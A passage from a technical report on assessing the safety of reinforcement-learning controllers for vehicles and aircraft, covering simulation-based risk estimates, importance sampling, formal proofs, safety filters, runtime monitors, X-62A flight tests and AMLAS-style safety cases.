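Each per-encounter figure is the chance of a collision multiplied by the chance that a collision injures someone. For example, if 1 cut-in in 2,000 led to a collision and 1 collision in 135 injured someone, the rate would be 3.7 per million cut-ins. The three scenarios add up to about 23 injuries per million hours, or one every 43,000 hours. This total overstates the risk if some encounters belong to two scenarios, because those encounters are counted twice.

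Most of the safety in this example comes from the simulated driver, who takes over when a collision warning sounds. Without that driver, the published figures imply about 350 injuries per million hours, 15 times as many as with the driver. The simulated drivers react in 0.92 seconds on average and hardly ever take more than two seconds, so the model doesn't account for someone looking at a phone. An assessor should ask for the estimate both with and without the driver.

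Rare conditions can also account for much of the risk. In de Gelder and colleagues' scenario where the car ahead brakes, limiting the following car's braking to 3 m/s², as on a slippery road, raised the risk about 50-fold. Their estimate does not include how often such conditions occur. If slippery roads made up 2% of driving, they would nearly double the overall risk in that scenario.

The injury formula needs checking because, as printed, it implies that people who wear seat belts are about three and a half times as likely to be injured as people who do not. This is probably a sign error in the text, and an assessor could check it against the public code.

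The encounter rates came from human drivers, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that such rates depend on the system that is driving. If a learned controller left longer gaps and encountered twice as many cut-ins, each as dangerous as before, the total in the table would rise from 23 to about 41.

An authority can turn such estimates into limits. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate of harm in each scenario, with a separate maximum for each level of severity. However, harm adds up across scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues suggest starting with a list of 67 scenario types, and a vehicle that just met the limit in all of them could cause 67 times the harm that a single limit allows.

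### Simulating dangerous cases more often

Failures are also rare in realistic simulated traffic. If a controller crashes in 1 cut-in out of 10,000, then 10,000 simulated cut-ins produce about one crash, which is too few for a useful estimate. In importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and then give each crash less weight to compensate:

collision probability ≈ (1/N) Σ R(xⱼ) × f(xⱼ) / g(xⱼ).

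Here N is the number of runs, and xⱼ describes the speeds and distances in run j. R is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The function f is the probability density of xⱼ in real traffic, and g is its density in the tests.

Suppose that 1 cut-in in 1,000 is very close, and that the controller crashes in a tenth of the very close ones and in no others. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. If a tester simulates 10,000 cut-ins and makes half of them very close, about 500 will end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the true share of very close cut-ins divided by their share in the test, which is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated crash rate is then 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The random error is about 4%. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 5 million runs to be as precise.

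To find dangerous cases, de Gelder and colleagues first ran 10,000 ordinary simulations of each scenario. They picked the 200 runs that came closest to a collision and drew most of the new cases from similar conditions. This works well if a controller's crashes resemble its near misses. But a learned policy might also fail in an isolated situation surrounded by safe ones, which the new runs could easily miss.

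The weights also depend on f, which nobody knows exactly. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) shows how much this uncertainty can matter. It estimates f in two ways from 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German motorways. Kernel density estimation spreads a little probability around each recorded cut-in. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes a simple bell curve until it fits the data.

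With the same recordings and simulated driver, kernel density estimation gave a collision probability about 40 times higher than the normalizing flow did. The normalizing flow fitted the cut-ins better overall, but not at the extremes, where the crashes happen. The true probability was unknown, and more simulation would not show which estimate was closer, because both depend on assumptions about cases that the recordings barely contain. A developer who reports only the lower estimate makes the same vehicle look 40 times safer. An assessor should ask for results from at least two traffic models and assume the worse result.

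### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures by letting an algorithm vary the situation until the vehicle crashes. In adversarial testing, for example, the algorithm controls other simulated road users to provoke a crash. The share of runs that fail does not measure how often the vehicle would crash on the road, because the search favors situations that lead to crashes. If a search produces 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, all 50 could be variations of one event that happens once in a billion miles, or of one that happens every day.

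A search for failures can yield a failure rate if the testers also know how likely each provoked manoeuvre is in normal traffic. The best-known example is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which used RL to train the surrounding traffic instead of the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the team removed the long stretches of driving data in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light.

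Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks while a computer added simulated vehicles around it. They report that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 without biasing the result. At a factor of 10,000, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for fatal crashes would shrink to 27,500. The car's brakes and steering were real, which removes one source of error, but the estimated crash rate still depends on how well the simulated traffic matches real drivers.

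Other methods, such as STARLA, search for faults in policies trained by RL. STARLA uses an evolutionary algorithm to combine and alter recorded runs of the policy. A machine-learning model guides the search by predicting which of the new runs are likely to contain a fault. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of runs. The test tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, both far simpler than driving in traffic.

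*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) distinguishes functional faults, in which the policy reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns a low reward. A car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn a high reward. A tester who looks for failures only among low-reward runs would miss this fault, so testers need a separate definition of "unsafe", taken from the hazard analysis.

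Some crashes that a search finds are unavoidable, such as when another car swerves into the vehicle from half a metre away. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) describe a way to exclude such cases, which they used to test policies that play Super Mario Bros. Their algorithm looks for a way through the level and backs up whenever it reaches a dead end. The points it backs up to are dangerous but still allow an escape, so the testers place the policy there and see what it does. If testers could do the same for a vehicle, each crash would be the policy's fault, because the search would already have found a safe way out.

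### From a search to a decision

DEPLOY-RL uses a search to decide whether a trained policy may go into service. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, tested it on industrial processes and not on vehicles, using simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. The method has four steps:

1. The search varies disturbances such as sensor noise and delay. It concentrates on the boundary between the conditions that the policy handles and those in which it fails, and favours conditions that are likely in use.
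2. A neural network takes the results and predicts whether the policy would fail in more than 5% of the expected operating conditions.
3. The testers compare such predictions with fresh simulations of 500 other policies and derive a safety margin from the errors.
4. The method approves the policy, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant.

The fresh simulations are essential because the search deliberately oversamples borderline conditions, so its results do not represent normal use. DEPLOY-RL needed about 150 simulations per search, while two of the comparison methods needed about 300. On average, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, and it reached a definite decision for 88.6% of all policies.

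The method's guarantee is weaker than these results, because it ensures only that at most 10% of all policies will be both unsafe and approved. If the method approved 20 out of 100 policies, half of those 20 could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate comes from the same pool as the 500 comparison policies, so it no longer holds if the developer trains many policies and submits the best.

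A 5% failure rate would also be far too high for a vehicle. To apply the method at a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 missions, testers would need about 10,000 simulated missions for each comparison policy, or 5 million in total. Jang, Baek and colleagues warn against using the method in place of established certification in fields such as aviation. Its most useful parts for vehicles are the option to abstain and the use of separate runs to find failures and to measure them.

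### How an outsider can check a simulator

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same manoeuvre in it and in the real vehicle and compare the results. Comparing only whether each run passed or failed gives little information. Even if the two agree in all 60 pairs of runs, they could still disagree in up to 5% of cases, by the same binomial bound that applies to road tests. The real failure rate could then be about 5% even if the simulated rate is 1 in 10,000.

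Comparing distances and speeds gives much more information from each run. Suppose paired flights of the delivery drone show that the simulator overstates the drone's closest distance to a tree by up to 10 cm. The assessor can then count every simulated flight that comes within 35 cm of a tree as a breach of the 25 cm limit. This correction is reliable only if the paired flights include wind and hard manoeuvres, where simulators tend to be least accurate.

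The paper mill team checked its simulator against production records it had set aside. It compared the spread of the measurements, their pattern over time and the mill's response to a sudden change of setting. For a car, the last test would be to command sharp braking and compare the simulated and real deceleration. But a learned policy may take the machine into states that the previous controller avoided, and old records may not cover those states.

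A sensitivity test shows how much an error in each assumption would change a simulation's results. The assessor changes one assumption at a time, such as tyre grip, sensor delay or the reaction time of other drivers, and repeats the simulations. If 10% less grip triples the number of crashes, the developer has to measure grip accurately or show that the vehicle is safe at the lower value. If the results barely change, that assumption needs less evidence.

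The assessor also needs to know which versions of the simulator, the traffic model and the policy produced each result, and can confirm this with little effort by rerunning a few archived tests. The last check is to test the policy on scenarios that the developer has never seen. These should stay secret until the policy is final, and a developer who retrains after failing should face a new set.

The United Nations bodies that write vehicle rules have guidelines for validating automated driving, known as the New Assessment/Test Method. These guidelines set five criteria for judging a simulation. The last column gives examples of evidence that an assessor could request.

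| Criterion | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what are the risks of relying on it? | A list of effects that it leaves out, such as glare or overheated brakes |
| Accuracy | How closely does it reproduce real measurements? | Paired runs, with the largest errors as well as the average |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Software tests, sensitivity results and version history |
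| Usability | What training do its users need, and how well does the developer manage its use? | Records of who ran the tests and how |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this vehicle and its operating domain? | A map of the conditions in which real tests have confirmed it |

None of the criteria includes a numerical threshold, so two assessors could disagree about whether a simulator is accurate enough. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the UN groups' working papers, lists draft guidance from May 2026 that also covers the credibility of simulations. A related proposal would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, including tests at or beyond the edge of the operating domain, provided they stay within the simulation's capabilities. Tests outside the operating domain are often the hardest to simulate well, so this condition could exclude some of the most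 informative tests.

### Why RL widens the simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between the vehicle's behaviour in the simulator and in reality. It can affect any controller, but RL makes it worse because training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors.

Suppose a simulated car can brake at 8 m/s² but the real one only at 7. From 25 m/s (90 km/h), the simulated car stops in 39 metres and the real one in just under 45. A cautious hand-written controller that stops 10 metres short of an obstacle in the simulator also stops in time on the road. An RL policy rewarded for speed may learn to brake later and stop only 2 metres short. On the road, it would hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h, although it never crashed in training.

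If the simulator used for training makes the car brake too well, testing the policy in the same simulator cannot reveal the error. Choosing among many policies makes the problem worse, since the one with the best simulated record may be the one that benefits most from the simulator's errors. An assessor should therefore repeat important tests in a second simulator with an independently built model of the vehicle. If the results differ widely, the assessor has to test the real vehicle.

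Small errors can also build up. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes how differences between training and use can push a vehicle into situations for which the policy had little data and few examples of recovery. The vehicle may still be safe at that moment, but the policy goes on to steer it into danger. Comparing single actions would miss this, so paired runs have to last long enough for the errors to build up.

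DEPLOY-RL found that the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when operating conditions differed by 10% from those assumed, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 30% figure to 9.2%. The plants were simulated, so these results show the effect of a known mismatch but not how large the mismatch with a real plant would be.

Evidence from physical machines is more limited. In the roundabout test, travel times were shorter after training with noise, which suggests that the policy trained without noise had relied too much on the simulator's exact behaviour. However, travel times provide little evidence about crashes. Varying grip, delays and sensor noise during training is a sensible precaution, but it prepares the policy only for the kinds of error the developer thought to vary.

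None of these results gives a general correction factor, so an authority should require paired runs with the policy it is about to approve. Without them, simulation can still reveal faults and show which of two versions handles the same simulated traffic better. But a simulated rate of one crash in a million hours would then describe only the simulator, so the authority should not use it to choose a row of the risk matrix.

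## Proofs about the policy and limits on what it may do

Tests and simulations estimate how often a policy fails, while a proof can rule out a particular kind of failure, as long as the mathematical model behind it matches the real vehicle. Developers can also leave the policy unproven and add a safety filter, which checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces unsafe ones, so the assessor has to trust the filter but not the policy.

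### Following every possible state at once

Reachability analysis follows a whole range of situations at once, whereas a simulation follows one drive. Suppose a car is catching up with a slower one that holds its speed. The gap is between 40 and 42 metres, the closing speed is between 10 and 11 m/s, and the policy brakes at 2 m/s² everywhere in this range. One second later, the closing speed is between 8 and 9 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 9 to 10 metres, to between 30 and 33 metres. The analysis repeats this calculation from the new range of gaps and closing speeds, called a "box", using whatever action the policy takes there, and checks whether any box contains a gap of zero.

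The new box is slightly too big because it includes a gap of 33 metres at a closing speed of 9 m/s, which no car from the first box could reach. This error is on the safe side, because the boxes always include every possible state. If no box contains a collision, the policy is safe in the model. Once the latest boxes all lie inside the ones before them, no new state can arise, so the proof holds for a drive of any length.

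If a box contains a collision, the danger may be real or may only result from the boxes being too large. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a simulated car. The car's controller did nothing unsafe in 1,000 runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, but the analysis found a possible violation after three time steps. The researchers could not tell whether the runs had missed a rare fault or the boxes were too coarse. Their program took 42 seconds to change the controller's action in 39 small regions, and the proof then succeeded.

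### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function, usually written h, that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The analyst proves that the vehicle can never take h below zero. For the car that is catching up, a suitable function is

h = gap − v² / 2b,

where v is the closing speed and b the hardest possible braking. It gives the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. When h is negative, the cars have not touched yet but a collision is already unavoidable.

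If the car brakes at a rate a, then h changes at a rate of −v(1 − a/b). A control barrier function adds a rule about how fast h may fall: its rate of change plus αh must never be negative, where α is a constant that the designer chooses. For this car, the rule becomes

a ≥ b(1 − αh / v).

With b at 6 m/s², v at 10 m/s and α at 0.5 per second, the rule requires no braking at a gap of 30 metres, at least 2.5 m/s² at 20 metres, and the full 6 m/s² at 8.3 metres. An analyst can prove a policy safe by showing that it brakes at least as hard as the rule requires in every state where h is not negative. If the policy sometimes brakes less, a filter can use the same inequality to raise the braking to the required minimum.

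### How large a system the proofs can handle

The computation needed for reachability analysis grows quickly with the number of variables in the model. If the analysis divides each variable into 100 intervals, a model with two variables has 10,000 boxes and a model with ten has 10²⁰. The car-following problem of Kresse and colleagues has only two variables. Their program took about 2 seconds to prove and repair a controller when they gave it the exact boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, and 19 seconds when they did not. These controllers were a special type that converts exactly into a logic circuit. For ordinary neural networks, a comparison method that used the same boundary took about half an hour on average.

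After another 200,000 training steps with a method meant to improve safety, all the retrained controllers had violations even in simulated runs, and some drove much worse than before.

Other researchers have handled larger models without proving anything about the learned policy itself. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained one policy to fly a simulated quadrotor and another to return it to a small region near a steady state, where a simple controller with a proof takes over. A built-in filter computes at each step whether the recovery policy would succeed, and allows the flying policy only actions that keep recovery possible, so neither policy needs a proof.

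In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) let the policy choose only among hand-designed controllers. These share one mathematical safety certificate, so the drone stays within its limits however often the policy switches between them and however poorly it chooses.

| | Vehicle, all simulated | Variables | What the proof rules out | What has to be true |
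|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse and colleagues | Car behind another car | 2 | A rear-end collision | The car ahead holds its speed |
| Yun and colleagues | Quadrotor flying a loop | 10 | Leaving the set limits | The equations of motion are known and contain no randomness |
| Tsai and colleagues | Hovering quadcopter | 14 | Straying too far from the planned path | The model is accurate and the motors never reach their limits |

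The last two columns matter more to an assessor than the number of variables. The car-following proof does not cover braking by the car ahead, a common cause of rear-end collisions. Tsai and colleagues say that their certificate covers tracking errors and no other physical limit, so a drone could satisfy it and still hit a tree on its planned path. All these proofs also assume that the policy's readings of gap, speed or position are correct or nearly correct.

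The proof can also contain mistakes. Kresse and colleagues say they used generative AI to help write their proofs and derive some of the formulas for the boxes, and that at least one of them checked the results. An acceptance authority should want someone outside the team to recheck the proof, ideally with different software.

### Checking the assumptions in use

For vehicles whose motion is partly random, analysts use a certificate whose value must fall on average, but not necessarily at every step. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, devised a way to check during operation whether it still does. Their monitor keeps a running score, as if betting that the certificate is wrong. While the certificate holds, the score cannot rise on average, so a growing score is evidence against the certificate.

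One example is a robot that moves towards a target and slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. In a simplified version that bets a fixed fraction of the winnings on each step, each slip multiplies the winnings by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies them by 0.875, so the average gain is zero. If the alarm sounds when the winnings reach 100 times the initial stake, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%. On a steeper slope where the robot slips half the time, the alarm would sound after about 50 steps.

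The method limits false alarms but does not guarantee how soon a real change triggers the alarm. It would suit gradual changes such as tyre wear better than sudden ones such as a patch of ice, where the car may crash before the monitor has enough evidence.

### A stopping-distance filter

The simplest filter for a car needs only one formula. Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The filter checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to take hold, so the total delay is 0.4 seconds. The filter's designer assumes braking at 7 m/s² and adds 2 metres for measurement errors. The gap at which the filter has to take over is

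20 × 0.4 + 20² / (2 × 7) + 2 = 8 + 28.6 + 2 = 38.6 metres.

When the car is more than 38.6 metres from the obstacle, the filter does not restrict the policy. At 38.6 metres, the filter overrides the policy and brakes fully, and the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle.

The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the policy might be accelerating the car when the filter takes over. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, it needs 39.1 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though every component worked as designed. The designer has to include the hardest acceleration the policy can command in the formula.

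A larger error comes from the road. Braking at 7 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.71, which is realistic for dry asphalt. If the road is slippery and the filter still takes over at 38.6 metres, this happens:

| Road | Friction | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, as assumed | 0.71 | 7.0 m/s² | 36.6 m | No impact |
| Wet | 0.5 | 4.9 m/s² | 48.8 m | 36 km/h |
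| Packed snow | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 108 m | 60 km/h |

The 2-metre margin is enough only if the car can brake at about 6.5 m/s² or more. Below that, the formula is still correct, but its guarantee no longer applies to this road. The designer could assume snow at all times, but the filter would then take control 110 metres before any obstacle, and the car could hardly drive in a town. The car could instead estimate friction while driving, but friction is difficult to measure directly.

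The guarantee also depends on the car starting in a safe state. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead on a dry road, the car hits them at about 55 km/h even though the filter reacts at once. Only driving more slowly before the pedestrian appeared would have helped. The filter therefore has to limit the car's speed where the view is poor, and to set that limit someone has to decide how far away a hidden pedestrian might be.

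### Shields, backup controllers and predictive filters

The stopping-distance filter is a small example of the Simplex design, in which a capable but unproven controller runs the vehicle and a simple, trusted one stands by. A switch transfers control to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe. The assessor has to examine the trusted controller, which here is full braking, and the switching rule, which here is the 38.6-metre threshold.

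A shield applies the same idea to systems with a limited number of states and actions. Software generates it from a formal safety rule and a simplified, pessimistic model of the surroundings. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) explain in *RECREG* that this limits classical shields to known surroundings or simple rules. Their version learns a backup policy and lets the main policy act only while the estimated risk stays within a set limit. For example, a limit of 1% per trip of 1,000 steps would allow 0.001% per step. They prove the guarantee for small problems whose states fit in a table. For policies with large neural networks, the guarantee depends on a learned model estimating the risks correctly, so an assessor would have to check that model as well.

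Predictive safety filters plan several steps ahead. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the vehicle within its limits and starts as close as possible to the action the policy proposes. This changes the policy's actions less than a sudden switch does, but the computer has to solve an optimisation problem many times a second, and the assessor needs to know what happens when it does not find a solution in time.

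*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for aircraft that avoids the optimisation. The filter repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a fixed backup manoeuvre now, such as returning to level flight, and records the smallest safety margin along that path. As this margin shrinks, the filter mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the command. If the pilot asks for 1 g, the backup manoeuvre requires 5 g and the mix is a quarter backup, the aircraft pulls 2 g.

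### Two road-vehicle studies

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) put a predictive filter around a policy that makes a simulated car drift, or slide through a bend under control. The car started at 60 km/h. The policy chose the curve to follow and an estimate of the road friction, and a conventional controller operated the steering and the driven wheels. The filter was meant to keep the car within 1.5 metres of its path.

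With the filter, the average sideways deviation fell by 26% and the average heading error by 42%. But early in training, some runs still ended because the car strayed beyond the 5-metre limit, even though the filter was making large corrections. One possible reason is that the filter's model assumes constant speed and rotation throughout the prediction, which poorly describes a car losing control. The filter also corrects only the curve. The policy's friction estimate goes straight to the controller, so a wrong estimate could destabilise the car without the filter reacting.

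The conventional controller must produce a result every 0.05 seconds and takes 0.048 seconds on average, so some results probably arrive late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, where computing time is short, developers could leave out the filter after enough training. An assessor should not accept this based on tests with the filter on, because the car without the filter is a different system.

*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a barrier function in the reward, to penalise actions that break the barrier condition, and not to correct the controls. The simulated vehicles, which have a wheelbase of 16 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s, cross an intersection and share their positions by radio link. Xu and Alrifaee also calculated the corrections a safety filter would have made, without applying them. These came to 1.3% for their best policy, compared with 1.9% and 10.0% for policies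 trained with two ordinary rewards.

A policy that needs little correction is useful because the filter rarely interferes with it. But nothing prevents this policy from choosing an unsafe action, so the barrier function provides no guarantee here. The performance score also does not show how many collisions occurred. It adds a point for each vehicle that gets across, subtracts a point for each collision and deducts a little for rough driving, so the best score of 8.5 could mean nine crossings and no collisions, or nineteen crossings and ten collisions.

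### Monitors that predict a violation

A filter needs a model of the vehicle. Without a good one, developers can train a monitor to recognise the signs of an approaching failure. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that uses the policy's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each possible action. A machine-learning model compares the pattern of these values with those from earlier runs that ended safely or badly, and raises an alarm when a violation seems likely.

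In tests, the monitor predicted all 99 violations in one standard control exercise and all 132 in another. A simulated car on a three-lane motorway crashed in 59 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor predicted 40 of these crashes and missed 19, or about a third. Under its most cautious rule, it also raised 46 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alarms were justified. Stricter rules reduced the false alarms only to 40 and 38.

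These figures would look far worse for a good controller. Suppose a car crashes on 1 trip in 10,000 and the monitor has the same error rates. In 10,000 trips, the monitor would raise about 490 false alarms and have a 68% chance of catching the one crash, or roughly 700 false alarms for each correct one. A driver would soon ignore them. If each alarm made the car brake hard, the alarms might cause more crashes than they prevented.

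The warnings on the motorway came about three time steps before the crash on average, and sometimes only one. An assessor should convert this into seconds and compare it with the time the driver or the brakes need. The monitor also works only for policies that choose from a list of actions and produce Q-values, and it learns from failures, which are rare with a good policy. Because it relies on the policy's own estimates, it may miss the dangers that those estimates get wrong. It can support a filter, but an assessor should not count it as independent protection.

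### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reports that four teams flew different AI algorithms on it in an early campaign, with a safety pilot on board who could take control. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

Official accounts call the software machine learning and do not specify RL, but a connection to RL is likely. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traces the programme back to a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that chose among several RL policies. Other entries followed hand-written rules, so some algorithms on the aircraft may not have come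 from RL.

The people responsible for safety did not rely on the algorithms. A safety pilot named Gray told The Air Current that the team left unchanged the aircraft's existing "safety trips", which intervene when it exceeds a set limit. He called the algorithms "completely unproven robots", yet every test was rated low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight. That rating makes sense only if the trips and the pilot are expected to catch anything dangerous the software does. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers swapped algorithms on board within minutes. This would be hard to justify if each approval depended on analysing the policy.

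The team also increased the danger gradually. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the tests began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If this was the closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. A pilot cannot reliably notice and correct a mistake in that time, so separation must have depended largely on planning and automatic limits. The programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. An assessor would want proof that none of these changes affected the trips.

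*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a wingman aircraft flown by a neural network with a safety filter. Besides the filter, the plan has a human fly the aircraft to and from the test range, lets the network fly only in clear weather and between two fixed altitudes, and runs every scenario in simulation first. The lower altitude limit, if enforced, removes the danger of hitting the ground and requires no knowledge of the network.

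Singletary and colleagues later tested their blending filter on the same X-62A. In 14 scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its limits on g-forces, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, but deliberate attempts to defeat a filter are a harder test than ordinary flying. However, a human was flying the aircraft, and the evidence for an RL policy under this kind of filter comes from a simulation of the aircraft in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), where the researchers had to tune the filter's parameters to prevent violations.

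The X-62A is good evidence that an authority can let an unproven policy fly an aircraft if it trusts the limits placed on the policy. It is weaker evidence for a car sold to the public, because the X-62A had a test pilot watching for mistakes, a closed range and plenty of height to recover.

### Questions to ask about a filter

If the filter and the policy share a sensor, a computer or a power supply, they count as one protection under MIL-STD-882E, not two. For example, if both get the gap to the vehicle ahead from the same camera, and the camera misses a white lorry against a bright sky, the policy keeps driving and the filter does not stop it. The assessor can test for shared sensors by blinding one sensor at a time.

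The assessor should ask how often the filter has to correct the policy, because the rate of dangerous actions depends on this as well as on the filter's reliability. If the policy needs correcting once in 100 hours and the filter fails on 1 in 1,000 of these occasions, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 hours on average. If an update makes the policy need correcting every hour, one gets through every 1,000 hours, even though the filter is unchanged. The developer should therefore log every intervention, and the authority should set a rate above which the approval lapses. The assessor should also ask whether the filter was on during training, because a policy that never experienced the results of its mistakes may have learned to rely on the filter.

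The fallback can itself cause an accident. Full braking avoids the obstacle ahead but may cause a collision from behind, and an aircraft that pulls up may climb into another. The hazard analysis has to include the fallback's actions, both when intervention is needed and when a false reading triggers it. A fallback that needs working brakes or a clear view also has to be tested with failed brakes or a blocked view.

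Good performance with a well-behaved policy is weak evidence that a safety filter works. The filter's guarantee is supposed to hold for any policy, so the assessor can test it by replacing the policy with a short program that always requests the worst action, such as full acceleration towards the obstacle. This test needs no access to the policy's weights or reward function. The assessor should run it on the real vehicle, on the most slippery surface in the operating domain, and record the smallest gap to the obstacle and the longest response time of the filter's computer.

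## How an assessor reads a safety case

When a developer asks for approval, the evidence may include a list of hazards, thousands of simulated missions, a proof and a safety filter. None of these alone shows that the vehicle is safe enough, so the developer connects them in a safety case. The document can be very long. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) mentions one for air traffic control that has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents. An assessor spends most of the time comparing each claim in the safety case with what its evidence measured.

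### Claims, arguments and evidence

In their safety case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brakes stop the car within 40 metres". Evidence is the factual material behind the claim, such as brake test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A claim with no argument or evidence to support it is an assumption.

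Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of a small bus on a factory site, and a separate emergency brake stops the bus when a sensor detects a person ahead. The developer claims that the bus will not hit anyone who steps into its path at least 10 metres away. Three smaller claims support this one:

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The bus never exceeds 5 m/s | Tests of a speed limiter while a program demands full speed | Does the limiter also work downhill? |
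| The sensor detects anyone within 10 metres | 300 trials without a miss | Were any trials at night or in rain? |
| The bus stops within 6 metres of detecting someone | 20 brake tests, the longest stop being 5.6 metres | Was the bus full, and was the ground as slippery as it gets? |

The argument is that a bus needing 6 metres to stop can't reach a person 10 metres away. It has two weak points. The 300 trials support only a miss rate below about 1%, so the main claim should not include "never". The three smaller claims are also not quite enough, because the policy might be able to release the brake before the bus has stopped. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "side claim" for the statement that the smaller claims are sufficient. They often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but a real safety case has to justify them.

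The case also assumes that people step out at least 10 metres ahead of the bus. If a worker walks out from behind a parked lorry 4 metres ahead, the bus may hit them, and the collision would not contradict anything in the safety case.

This case is fairly easy to check because it contains almost no claims about the policy. Without the emergency brake, the developer would have to claim that the policy itself slows down for people, and support that claim with evidence from the policy's training and testing.

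### From AMLAS to AMLAS-RL

AMLAS is a procedure for building this kind of support. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Describe the learned component, the vehicle and its surroundings, and decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Translate these requirements into terms that developers can measure.
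3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model with data that had no influence on the training.
6. Install the model in the vehicle and test the two together.

At the end of each stage, the developer completes a template argument with the evidence from that stage. The completed arguments form the safety case for the learned component.

AMLAS covers only that component. The developer states as an assumption that the requirements from the vehicle's safety analysis are correct, and someone else has to justify them. For the factory bus, an AMLAS case could show that the policy slows down for people 10 metres away, but not that 10 metres is far enough. An assessor therefore also needs the safety case for the whole vehicle.

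Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where developers collect a dataset before training. In RL, the policy produces its own data by acting in a simulator, so Imrie and colleagues adapted the procedure as AMLAS-RL, which replaces the training, testing and verification datasets with three plans. The training plan specifies the simulator, how each run starts and ends, and what the developers record. The internal test plan specifies how the developers will evaluate the trained policy. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers may not see while building the system, so they cannot train the policy specifically for those tests.

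In reinforcement learning, four properties that AMLAS requires of data apply to the simulator and the training plan. The simulated sensor readings must match those in the real vehicle (relevance), and the simulated physics must be right (accuracy). The simulator must cover the operating domain (completeness), and the training must repeat situations often enough for the policy to learn them (balance).

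AMLAS-RL also changes the last stage of AMLAS. Developers who follow AMLAS log the model's outputs when something goes wrong. Under AMLAS-RL, they must log whole sequences of situations and actions. This guidance is far more specific than the four-claim sketch by Bragg and Habli.

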